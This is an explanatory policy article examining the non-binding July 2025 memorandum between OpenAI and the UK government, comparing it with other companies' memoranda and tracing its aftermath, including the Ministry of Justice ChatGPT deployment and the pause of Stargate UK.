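# The July 2025 memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the UK government

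## What the memorandum says and what it binds anyone to

On 21 July 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) on artificial intelligence with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that then ran AI policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, signed it. The MoU is a written statement of shared intentions and has no legal force. It covers the use of AI in public services and business, AI infrastructure in Britain, and work on the security risks of advanced models.

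Kyle wanted economic growth. The economy was barely growing that summer, with forecasts of 0.1% to 0.2% for the second quarter, according to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*. Kyle had dined with Altman in March and April, and had told a podcast interviewer that global companies now innovate on a scale the British state cannot match. In the government's press release on the signing, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, he argued that the partnership would bring more of OpenAI's work to Britain, along with well-paid jobs and infrastructure investment, and give the country some agency over where the technology goes.

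OpenAI had a commercial interest in the UK. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) ranked the country among its top three for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models. It had opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023, and by July 2025 more than 100 people worked there. The government already used OpenAI's models in several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants, including Consult, which sorts the public's replies to government consultations. On GOV.UK, the government's website, another OpenAI model answered small businesses' questions about rules and support. All of this predates the memorandum, so OpenAI's presence in Whitehall can't be credited to it.

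The policy behind the signing was the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), 50 recommendations that the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford drew up for ministers, who published them on 13 January 2025. Its proposals on computing power and on AI companies are relevant to OpenAI. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers promised to expand publicly controlled computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to create AI Growth Zones, where data-centre builders get better access to power and help with planning approval. The first was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire, starting at 100 megawatts with plans to reach 500. Ministers also said they would set up a unit to strengthen "sovereign" AI, which would form partnerships with AI firms, support them through the Growth Zones, help them bring in staff and introduce them to the national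 security agencies.

The partnerships began a month later with Anthropic, OpenAI's American rival. Ministers called that agreement the work of the new Sovereign AI unit and said they would seek similar ones. The same UK government announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, renamed the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks, as the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its focus would be on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and explicitly not on bias or freedom of speech. The OpenAI memorandum in July therefore joined an existing series of partnerships and could refer to an existing institute.

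### The four sections, verb by verb

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is fewer than 700 words long. The things the parties "will" do are mostly collaborating and identifying, and almost everything newsworthy comes after the words "may include".

In Section 1, a statement of belief, DSIT and OpenAI call AI potentially the most transformative technology of the age and declare a shared vision of a British AI industry "rooted in democratic values". Only one sentence has some content, the statement that the partnership "will support the UK's goal to build sovereign AI". "Sovereign AI" is used loosely for a country's ability to build, run or control AI itself, but the parties explain it here as Britain continuing to drive critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology. That standard is easy to meet, since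 a country could arguably do so by hosting a foreign company's researchers, as Britain already was in London.

The government later described sovereign capability in more demanding terms. When a House of Commons committee asked for a definition, the next Technology Secretary, Kendall (2025), replied in a letter that the UK needs domestic infrastructure to develop and deploy AI, and needs to help promising British companies grow and compete with incumbents. OpenAI is one of the industry's clearest examples of an incumbent. The memorandum uses the word "sovereign" three times, but never precisely enough for anyone to check whether the partnership has delivered sovereignty.

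Section 2 covers the adoption of AI in government and business. OpenAI and DSIT "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for deploying advanced models to help civil servants work more efficiently and to make public services easier for small businesses and citizens to navigate. A few meetings and a list of ideas would satisfy this commitment. The collaboration "may include" projects across departments in the sensitive areas of justice, defence and security, and education technology. It may also include "exploring" how to deploy AI in the public sector in line with the UK's safety standards, along with skills workshops and efforts to get the public's views. Listing compliance with safety standards as optional is a little odd. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, since the standards apply to departments whatever OpenAI signs.

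Section 3 covers infrastructure in heavily hedged language. OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to deliver the priorities in the Action Plan, which does not commit it to building anything. This work may include "exploring" OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, joint efforts to strengthen Britain's ability to train, evaluate and deploy new models, and unspecified research facilities that use AI. The section gives no site and no quantity of power or chips, although the government had given both a place and a number of megawatts for Culham six months earlier. Two months later, in September, the UK government announced a Growth Zone in the North East of England that was expected to host part of Stargate UK, a data-centre project of OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British firm Nscale.

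Section 4, on technical information, has the firmest wording of the four. OpenAI and the UK government "will collaborate" to understand what AI models can do and what security risks they carry, and to mitigate those risks. Mitigation is a result, whereas the earlier sections describe only a search. This is also the only section where the parties could build on an existing working relationship, AISI's partnership with OpenAI. The "may include" list covers expanding that partnership with a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research, safeguards to protect the public, and better knowledge across government of how models are changing.

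### The closing clause and the gaps

Two sentences at the end set out the memorandum's legal status. Under the first, the memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". "Without prejudice" means that other rights and duties stay as they are. If a department has a contract with OpenAI, or signs one later, that contract applies on its own terms, unchanged by the memorandum.

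The second sentence says, clumsily, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This evidently means that signing neither gives OpenAI a claim on future government purchases nor excludes it from them. Other companies are not excluded either. Engadget pointed out in *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* that ministers can still accept a deal from Anthropic on its Claude models. Neither party to the memorandum could sue the other for failing to act on it.

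The memorandum contains no sum of money, deadline or end date. It names no project, gives OpenAI no exclusive position and includes no measure of success. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* noted the lack of a measure within the week, and the government has not supplied one since. In March 2026 an MP asked whether ministers had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The written reply from the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), named none. It referred the MP to the published texts and gave examples of current work, including a collaboration between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice. These examples show that work is under way, but they do not answer the question about deliverables, and the natural reading is that there are none.

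The word "data" does not appear in the memorandum, although the BBC's same-day story said the agreement could give OpenAI access to government data. The closest provision is the information-sharing programme in section 4, and the government's press release describes information going from OpenAI to AISI. In September 2025, Narayan (2025) told Parliament in another written answer, *OpenAI*, that the memorandum grants no access to public data and does not commit the government to any spending.

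Narayan is right about the text, which grants no access to data. But the worry had a source in government policy. In its January response to the Action Plan, the UK government had listed "exploring making available high-potential data sets" among the ways its new unit might work with partner companies, and OpenAI was now a partner company in the ordinary sense of the words. The memorandum does not forbid access to data either, so a later agreement could provide it, subject to data protection law. That possibility is a large part of what campaigners objected to.

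In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI all go to the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet on the changes does not mention the memoranda. The one with OpenAI names DSIT as the party and has no end date or provision for a successor. Lawyers would have to resolve this if the memorandum were a contract, but it is a statement of intent, so its future depends on whether officials in the Cabinet Office choose to continue it.

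### What the press releases added

Most people met the agreement through the two announcements and never read the text. The government's goes well beyond it.

The press release goes further than the memorandum, most clearly on jobs. The memorandum doesn't mention employment, but in the release the UK government writes of plans to revitalise communities "with jobs and growth", and Kyle says the partnership will create high-paid technology jobs. In the memorandum, the parties agreed to explore OpenAI's "participation" in Growth Zones, which could mean only renting some servers. The release says OpenAI will explore investing in data centres, and possibly in the zones themselves. The memorandum also says the partnership "may include" a technical information programme, while the summary at the top of the release presents this as something OpenAI "will" do.

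The headline was about OpenAI's London office, but no clause in the memorandum requires OpenAI to hire anyone. OpenAI said it intended to expand in the UK, and described this as a separate decision "alongside" the agreement, with details to follow in the summer. The government linked the two, presenting the new research and engineering staff as people who would help deliver the partnership.

The release also mentions two large sums that are not OpenAI's money and do not appear in the memorandum. One is £2 billion of public money for the Action Plan. The other is up to £500 million for sovereign AI, which the release describes as going towards national AI champions and "partnering with world leading companies like OpenAI". Five months later, Kendall described the £500 million as support for British start-ups and growing companies and did not mention foreign partners.

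OpenAI's release is more restrained than the government's. It describes the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore" and follows the memorandum closely in three bullet points, which do not mention justice, defence, education or the Growth Zones. The grander claims about jobs and investment appear only in the quotation from Kyle. The government did print the non-binding clause in full, in the notes to editors at the bottom of its release.

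### Compared with the other companies' memoranda

It would be unfair to blame OpenAI and DSIT for vagueness if every document of this type is equally vague. For comparison, the government had also signed AI memoranda with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic by March 2026, according to the list Narayan (2026) gave Parliament in *Government Departments*.

The most similar document is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed on 13 February. Its closing clause matches OpenAI's word for word, so DSIT was evidently working from a template. Much of the rest is just as loose. "Securing the supply chain for advanced AI" gets one line and no explanation. But the main aim, improving how citizens reach government information and services online, is narrower than in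 the OpenAI memorandum. The parties also name privacy as one of the principles that will guide the work, and the OpenAI text has no equivalent. The Anthropic document ends with two names and a date, both missing from the published OpenAI text, though press releases identify Altman and Kyle as the signatories.

Nvidia signed two memoranda on 9 June 2025, one about telecoms research and one about skills. They typically use "intends to", which is nominally weaker than "will", but the intentions are specific. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), which covers telecoms, the company intends to give British university researchers access to a named platform, AI Aerial, through two named programmes. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025), it supports an ambition to train the workforce over the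 next five years, and the parties list the means, from online courses to certificates that employers would recognise. The OpenAI memorandum covers skills only in the phrase "tailored AI skills workshops". Both Nvidia texts explicitly leave resources and timelines to later agreements.

The sharpest contrast is with the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which appeared on 11 December. Help for British science is a good subject for a comparison, since all four companies touch on it:

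| Company and date | What the parties wrote about research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | They intend to explore opportunities to advance science, drawing on Anthropic's capabilities and British research and data |
| Nvidia, June 2025 (telecoms) | Nvidia intends to provide universities with its AI Aerial platform, computing infrastructure, simulation tools and training |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | They may explore avenues to develop AI-enabled research infrastructure in areas of shared interest |
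| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | British scientists will receive priority access to DeepMind's latest scientific tools, four of them named |

The four tools are AI co-scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. DeepMind's promise is no more enforceable than OpenAI's, but people can check whether the company has kept it. A geneticist in Leeds can ask for AlphaGenome and see whether DeepMind provides it, whereas no event could be said to break OpenAI's promise.

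The two memoranda differ in the same way on security. DeepMind "will" deepen its work with AISI and give it priority technical access to its most advanced models, and its memorandum specifies some of the information to be exchanged, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The OpenAI memorandum lists an equivalent programme among the things the collaboration may include. On schools, DeepMind will seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on the national curriculum for England, while the OpenAI memorandum mentions only "education technology".

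The legal terms of DeepMind's memorandum are also more developed. It runs for 36 months and properly identifies the parties as the Secretary of State, acting on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC. It states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competing for contracts, that neither side intends to create conflicts of interest in procurement, and that the document creates no financial commitments. No personal data may pass between the parties without a separate data-sharing agreement. These terms closely match the questions people had been asking about the OpenAI deal since July. DSIT may have learned from the reception of the earlier text, or Google's lawyers may have been more particular.

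The vagueness was partly a choice, since DSIT and a company wrote specific, checkable sentences into a non-binding document in December. How much the vagueness matters in practice is less certain, because the loosely worded Anthropic memorandum still led to a project. Although the memorandum did not oblige it to, DSIT later picked Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, initially for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on what it signed in February 2025.

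## The case for the agreement and the case against it

The best argument for signing starts with the cost of training an advanced general-purpose model, which is more than £1 billion according to *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam. The British government's entire AI investment came to about £2 billion, so it was not going to build its own ChatGPT. If a few foreign companies will make the most capable models whatever ministers do, the government can either work with them or have very little say. Kyle took this view in the government's press release, saying that putting Britain at the front of AI "can't be achieved without companies like OpenAI".

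He said the country would gain "agency". He had explained the idea on a podcast that spring, saying that the countries at the forefront of AI "will get to shape how it goes" (quoted in The Guardian's *Deal to get ChatGPT Plus for whole of UK discussed*, 2025). On this view, a government with OpenAI's researchers in its capital and a minister who can get Altman on the phone will hear of changes earlier and have some chance of affecting them.

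Signing also committed no public money and left ministers free to buy from anyone. Refusing would not have made Britain less dependent on OpenAI, because Whitehall already used its models. Supporters quoted in City AM's *Labour's OpenAI deal lacks transparency* called the agreement a prudent early step. One of them, James Fisher of the data company Qlik, took it as a sign that the UK is "open for AI", but warned that success depends on good data infrastructure.

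The possible gains are large if the technology works. Sameer Vuyyuru, the AI chief at the outsourcing company Capita, thought an AI agent could help a civil servant process 30 or even 50 cases a day instead of 10. His figures are an estimate, and Capita has a commercial interest in them because it sells AI services to the public sector. Gordon Fletcher of the University of Salford told the BBC that the collaboration could free skilled staff for the rare, difficult cases that AI handles badly.

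This case is weakest on "agency". The memorandum gives Britain no say in OpenAI's decisions, so any influence it brings depends on goodwill. Either side is also free to leave the agreement.

### The critics

The best-known complaint came from the government's own party. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee, called the memorandum "very thin on detail" in The Guardian's *UK government urged to offer more transparency over OpenAI deal* (2025). She wanted to know what public data OpenAI would get for training, and wanted assurance that the data would stay in the UK and under UK law, but she did not ask ministers to cancel the agreement. She also brought up Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system that led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters.

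Martha Dark, who runs Foxglove, a group that campaigns for fairer technology, called the level of detail "hopelessly vague" and accused Kyle of putting "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse". These complaints can both hold if the vagueness lets officials and the company settle the important terms later, out of public view. Otherwise they are slightly at odds, since a text that promises almost nothing can't also give the company much control.

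Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, thought that signing a memorandum with any AI company was "just crazy". In remarks that Computing reprinted, he described policymakers as taken in by promises that AI would soon cure cancer and end poverty. He was objecting to AI hype in general, and his objection would apply equally to the Anthropic and Nvidia memoranda, so it helps little in judging this one.

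The most detailed criticism came from Megan Kirkwood, a researcher on competition in digital markets, in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (2025). She was alarmed that the agreement was broader than Anthropic's, and argued that automated tools in areas such as justice had proved inaccurate and likely to repeat bias. She found it ironic that Britain would build "sovereign AI" with an American firm's technology. She also expected the government to put off regulating American companies while it was courting them.

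### Public data

The dispute over data was confused because it involved three different issues. Under the memorandum, OpenAI may share more technical information with AISI about its models' capabilities and risks. Critics feared that the government would give OpenAI public datasets, such as health records, to train new models. Departments also put official information into AI tools they have bought, and the contract for each tool governs what happens to that information.

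Successive versions of the BBC's story on the signing show how the first two became mixed up. An early version already said that the agreement could give OpenAI access to government data. About an hour later, the BBC added a sentence quoting an "information sharing programme". The memorandum's full phrase is "technical information sharing programme", and it appears in a passage about AISI. The BBC left out both "technical" and the institute, so the quotation seemed to support the earlier claim about government data.

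The BBC gave no basis for its original line. Its journalists may have reasoned that software used in the courts or the army would handle their data, which would be a fair guess about later contracts.

The idea that the deal could give OpenAI access to government data spread quickly. The next day, The Guardian opened its report with calls for transparency about public data that "may be shared" with OpenAI. The story did not include DSIT's reply that the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets" until about an hour after publication. A month later, The Guardian was still reporting the idea in almost the same words as the BBC.

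The denial was accurate. Dark had said only that the government's "treasure trove" of data would be very valuable to OpenAI for training. Her Foxglove colleague Donald Campbell went further in *Keir Starmer's Government is Sleepwalking Britain*, writing that the deals with Google and OpenAI open up the country's data to train their tools. Nothing in the OpenAI memorandum supports that claim.

Like the memorandum, the denial left later access open, because DSIT added that "any future decisions in this space" would have to follow the usual processes. Onwurah had asked for openness about the terms of any access. The department replied that there was no access, but her question would apply again once someone proposed sharing a dataset.

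The data that officials enter into AI tools has received less attention, although it was already reaching OpenAI's models before the memorandum. When a department uses Consult to sort replies to a consultation, an OpenAI model processes what members of the public wrote. The contract determines whether the supplier may keep that text, where it stores it and whether it may train on it, so anyone worried about public data would learn more from the contracts than from the memorandum. Vuyyuru said that AI agents typically work on public data without taking ownership of it, but that doesn't settle how long a supplier keeps a copy. The memorandum affects public data indirectly, because it aims to find more uses for such tools.

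### Tenders and access to ministers

When a public body buys something above a certain value, it generally has to advertise the contract and compare bids against published criteria, and losing bidders can challenge the result. These rules did not apply to the memorandum because DSIT bought nothing by signing it. There was therefore no competition, and there were no losing bidders who could challenge the agreement.

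Kirkwood compared this with an agreement the government had made with Google Cloud earlier that month. A government source had said there was no public tender because "no money was changing hands". The Google case is more troubling. Free products can win customers as effectively as paid ones, and Google was to provide free technology and training across the public sector, while OpenAI had not yet agreed to supply anything.

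The memorandum could favour OpenAI even though it involves no payment. OpenAI helps officials "identify opportunities" for advanced AI, so it may learn what a department needs before any rival sees a tender. It can also influence how officials describe the problem, and a description written with one product in mind tends to suit that product. Engadget suggested that a show of early cooperation could win OpenAI a better deal later.

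The government replies that any later purchase must go through normal procurement, where rivals can bid. That protects against a rigged award, but less well against a specification that an incumbent helped to shape. Google and Anthropic have their own memoranda and can have the same conversations with the government, but most small British companies can't. UKAI, the trade body for the British AI industry, has repeatedly complained that the government's approach is too narrowly focused on big tech. This seems the fairest form of the favouritism charge, because the advantage goes to a group of large companies more than to OpenAI alone.

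Kyle's contacts with Altman made critics more suspicious. Official transparency records list their dinners that spring. Two sources told The Guardian that Kyle and Altman also talked in San Francisco about giving everyone in the UK access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That would be about £30 per resident, when a subscription cost $240 a year, so the figure presumably reflected a steep discount or far fewer users.

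People close to the talks said Kyle never took the idea seriously. A government spokesperson said they did not "recognise these claims", and DSIT said it had not pursued such a proposal or discussed it with other departments. There is no evidence that the dinners produced the memorandum or that anyone broke a rule. Meeting the head of OpenAI is part of a technology secretary's job. The records show that OpenAI had access few British start-ups could expect, but they don't show what the two men discussed.

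### How lock-in could happen without an exclusive deal

Lock-in, in which a customer depends on a supplier that has become costly to leave, can happen without an exclusive contract. For example, officials in a department that wants software to summarise case files might try OpenAI's model first because they have been meeting the company under the memorandum. They might do so at a low introductory price.

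If a department's trial of an OpenAI model goes well, staff learn how to phrase requests for that model, developers connect it to the case system, and the security team spends months approving it. When the contract comes up for renewal, a rival has to be good enough or cheap enough to justify repeating that work. OpenAI can then charge the department more than it could charge a new customer, by up to roughly the cost of switching. The department is still free to leave, but reasonable choices by every official have made leaving expensive.

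The market can also shift towards established companies. ai@cam describes public services that buy AI for efficiency and choose these companies by default. British firms then lack the large early customer that would give them revenue and a chance to test their products in real use, so fewer of them remain to bid for later contracts. Kirkwood saw a related risk in the memorandum's promise of resources for British start-ups. She expected the work to favour start-ups that build on OpenAI's tools, because OpenAI would be guiding it.

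MPs have since treated lock-in as an existing problem elsewhere in government. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that in June 2026 Onwurah's committee called for a "period of over-correction", with compulsory re-tendering and open-source standards. The committee also wanted the NHS to use a break clause in its contract with Palantir, the American data-analysis company, and the government to publish a costed exit plan by the end of the year. Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* argues that relying on a few suppliers weakens the government's position in price negotiations and creates a single point of failure.

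A language model can be easier to replace than Palantir's platform, which joins up an organisation's data and is hard to remove. A model mostly takes in text and returns text, so a carefully built tool can switch models with some retesting. Departments can limit the risk of being locked in to one supplier by designing for this from the start and by keeping their own records of how well each model performs. The memorandum neither requires nor prevents these steps.

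The government's better answer is that it has also signed agreements with OpenAI's rivals. A department that can choose between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT is in a decent position to bargain. This largely answers the fear of dependence on OpenAI, but it does much less to reduce dependence on the United States, since Anthropic, Nvidia and Google are also American. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only exception among the companies with AI memoranda.

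### Sovereign AI on American models

In May 2025, two months before Britain signed the memorandum, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme offering governments help with sovereignty (OpenAI, 2025). It would help them build data centres at home, give citizens a customised ChatGPT and set up funds for start-ups, "in coordination with the US government". In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership".

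Campbell noticed within days that the British memorandum resembled OpenAI for Countries. He also pointed out that OpenAI had urged the White House in March to promote the adoption of American AI around the world. The resemblance is partial, since the memorandum includes infrastructure, public services and support for start-ups, but no investment in Stargate, no start-up fund and no ChatGPT for every citizen. OpenAI's July announcement did not mention the programme, but two months later its *Introducing Stargate UK* presented the British data-centre project as part of OpenAI for Countries and as a follow-up to the memorandum.

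The programme is openly commercial. OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to run it from January 2026, and hopes to expand the reach of its products and encourage people to use them more, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. In November OpenAI signed a similar non-binding memorandum with Chile. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that a US Commerce Department programme for promoting American AI abroad is backing that deal. This doesn't prove bad faith towards Britain, but it makes Kirkwood's complaint about irony harder to dismiss, because the company helping Britain towards sovereign AI also has a part in Washington's export policy.

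Whether the two aims conflict depends on what "sovereign" means. OpenAI seems to use the word mainly to mean that the computers are in Britain. For Stargate UK, it promised models running on "local computing power", especially for work "where jurisdiction matters". OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) describes the aim as AI "served in the UK, for the UK". Local servers and OpenAI's later offer to store customers' data in Britain help with some legal and practical problems, but they do not give Britain control of the model.

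Hosting data centres may not give Britain control of the servers in them. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to research described in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies manage most of the rest remotely. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that if those companies or their governments restricted access, machines on British soil could become unusable.

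This risk became real in 2026, when US export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that later restrictions also affected OpenAI's latest models. Britain's agreements with several American companies did not protect it, because the US government could restrict all of them. In a July 2026 report, Onwurah's committee cited these restrictions and concluded that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technologies.

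The government's answer is that others will hesitate to cut Britain off if it leads in something they need. In a Commons debate that March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), an MP gave a half-serious example. If Britain led in protein folding, Google might be less inclined to "switch off ChatGPT" should Britain side with Denmark over Greenland. (ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, not Google.) Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* describes the July report's criticism of this idea of sovereignty. The idea is also hard for outsiders to assess, because ministers have declined on national security grounds to list the capabilities they count as sovereign, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

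ai@cam takes a more moderate position than either OpenAI or its fiercest critics. Its authors don't think Britain needs to make everything itself. They define sovereignty as keeping the ability to make strategic choices, and they accept foreign technology for many purposes, though domestic control may be necessary for some national security and democratic functions. Their objection is to the form of the partnerships, which they describe as agreements to get access to technology when they should be building British capacity. They would require companies to pass on knowledge and develop things jointly with British partners.

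By that standard the OpenAI memorandum does poorly. Resources for start-ups might build some capacity, and technical information for AISI might build expertise inside the state, but the memorandum guarantees neither. An American model is good enough for summarising consultation replies, since officials could go back to reading them if access stopped. It is a poor choice for anything the country would need during a dispute with Washington, and the memorandum lists defence and security as possible areas of work without distinguishing between these two kinds of use.

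By the autumn of 2026 this worry had spread beyond campaign groups. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argued that the country needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The government has started to back domestic suppliers, and in August its Sovereign AI unit invested in a British start-up that designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*). This could eventually reduce dependence on foreign chips, but a department that lost access to an American model would still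 need a replacement.

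## What followed in public services and data centres

A later project counts in the memorandum's favour only if it happened and would not have happened without the memorandum. Public service projects struggle to meet the second condition, because Whitehall was already using OpenAI's models in July 2025. One example is Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations. This typically took officials weeks, and OpenAI says Consult does it in minutes while experts still make the important decisions. Civil servants had Consult before the signing, along with other Humphrey tools and the business chatbot on GOV.UK. OpenAI mentioned Humphrey and Consult again in an October 2025 announcement about its progress since the memorandum. It didn't claim that the memorandum had produced them, but someone reading quickly could easily think it had.

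### ChatGPT at the Ministry of Justice

On 22 October 2025, three months after the signing, OpenAI announced the first new deployment, an agreement to give 2,500 Ministry of Justice employees access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations. The ministry had run a pilot first, which OpenAI said saved staff time on writing, compliance and legal work, research and document analysis. The company gave no figures.

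OpenAI and the government explained the origin of this agreement differently. OpenAI began its announcement with the memorandum and described the new agreement as "building on this momentum". The next day, ministers credited OpenAI's "ongoing partnership" with the Ministry of Justice in the UK Government's *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, which did not mention the memorandum. The ministry had launched its own AI plan earlier that year, and OpenAI said the agreement supported that plan.

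The timing suggests that the memorandum was not the main cause. The pilot was over by October, so unless it was very short, the ministry and OpenAI were probably talking by the summer. The memorandum lists justice as an area for possible projects. That may have prompted the work, or the drafters may have already known it was coming. The second explanation seems slightly more likely, but nobody has published the dates that would settle the question.

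Under a headline about OpenAI, the government also wrote in its release that thousands of staff would use AI to cut 240,000 days of administration. This is the most that AI "across the Ministry of Justice" might save in a year, as the government explained further down. It includes savings from Justice Transcribe, a tool the ministry built to record and transcribe probation officers' conversations with offenders, which more than a thousand officers were about to get. The government gave no separate estimate for ChatGPT. If the whole saving came from the 2,500 people with ChatGPT Enterprise, each would have to save 96 days a year, or over two-fifths of their working time.

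The same agreement brought data residency, which lets customers store their data in a particular country. From 24 October, OpenAI offered UK storage to British customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and its developer platform, and the Ministry of Justice was to be the first to benefit. The government said it had secured this through the ministry's partnership, while OpenAI linked it to the memorandum's aim of expanding sovereign AI. The government's account has some merit, since a ministry that handles criminal records is a good reason to offer local storage. But OpenAI was also selling the option to businesses and universities, and some of them would have wanted it regardless of the ministry.

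When an MP asked whether OpenAI's UK storage would face routine government security audits, Narayan did not promise any. He pointed to a planned law that would regulate data centres, including those OpenAI uses, and to existing rules under which departments check the security of their critical services. Suppliers that hold official or citizens' data also need at least Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. He added that questions about contracts with OpenAI were for the department concerned, so a question about how long OpenAI keeps a probation officer's files would go to the Ministry of Justice.

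### No trials at DSIT

In March 2026, DSIT said in response to a freedom of information request that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI" in the seven months after the signing, as reported in UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*. *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the request had asked what the government's priorities for the partnership were, when the public was likely to see any benefit and how many projects had passed the experimental stage.

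UKTN's headline is broader than the evidence. DSIT was answering only for itself, and only about trials "under" the memorandum. Its answer does not cover the pilot or the 2,500 ChatGPT accounts at the Ministry of Justice, which is a different department. It probably does not cover joint security work with AISI, then part of DSIT, because few officials would call that a trial. No one broke a promise either, since the memorandum is non-binding and never mentions trials.

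The reply still shows that, seven months after signing a document about using AI across government, DSIT could not identify any trial of its own under it. If officials saw the Ministry of Justice agreement as a product of the memorandum, the reply was an obvious place to mention it. But officials often answer FOI requests as narrowly as they can, so the omission is only weak evidence that they did not see it that way.

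Valliance, the self-described "AI-native" consultancy that made the request, earns money when organisations adopt AI. Its co-founder Tarek Nseir used the reply to argue that the government's problem is "delivery" and that slow progress makes people cynical about the technology. The firm's commercial interest affects how the story reads, though not what DSIT wrote. Nseir treated the lack of trials as a failure, but Dark or Kirkwood might have been relieved by it.

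The closest thing to a ministerial reply to Valliance is Narayan's written answer of 18 March, which responded to an MP's question about measurable deliverables. His only example of OpenAI's work outside security was its collaboration with the Ministry of Justice "to support businesses with AI innovation". This is unusual work for a ministry responsible for courts and prisons, and Narayan was presumably thinking of the data residency offer, which the government had presented as a benefit to British business. He did not mention the 2,500 staff. He said only that the government was working with the companies "to deliver on UK objectives" and did not attribute the work to the memorandum, so his answer and DSIT's reply can both be true.

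### Stargate UK, from "explore" to pause

The data-centre project, Stargate UK, is more clearly linked to the memorandum. OpenAI announced it with Nvidia and Nscale on 16 September 2025 and said it followed the memorandum, which had mentioned exploring infrastructure. Nscale would expand its planned capacity at several British sites, and Nvidia would provide the chips. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number might grow to 31,000 over time. This meant that OpenAI would look into becoming Nscale's customer.

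The chips would run OpenAI's models inside Britain for public services, finance, research and national security work. The company named only one site, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that would be part of the new North East AI Growth Zone. OpenAI also promised to bring its training programme, OpenAI Academy, to Britain to support the government's aim of teaching AI skills to 7.5 million workers by 2030.

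Five weeks later, in the October release about the Ministry of Justice, ministers described the plan in much firmer terms. They dropped the word "explore" and wrote that phase one "will see up to 8,000 NVIDIA GPUs" deployed early the next year. OpenAI had not used firmer wording in its own announcement the day before.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, nine days after the end of the quarter in which the first chips were due. The company said it continued to explore the project and would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026).

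When OpenAI paused the project, nobody had applied for planning permission for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park or begun building any, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The park already had about 35 megawatts of capacity, so a first batch of chips might have fitted into existing buildings, but there is no sign that anyone installed one.

### Why OpenAI stopped

Energy costs were a real obstacle, as the government effectively accepted in November 2025 when it announced help with electricity prices for Growth Zones. On 20 April 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electricity* (2026), the energy minister Michael Shanks said the government was bringing forward a consultation on discounts for data centres in areas with surplus power, including the North East. OpenAI had paused before the government settled the details of a discount that might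 have helped the company.

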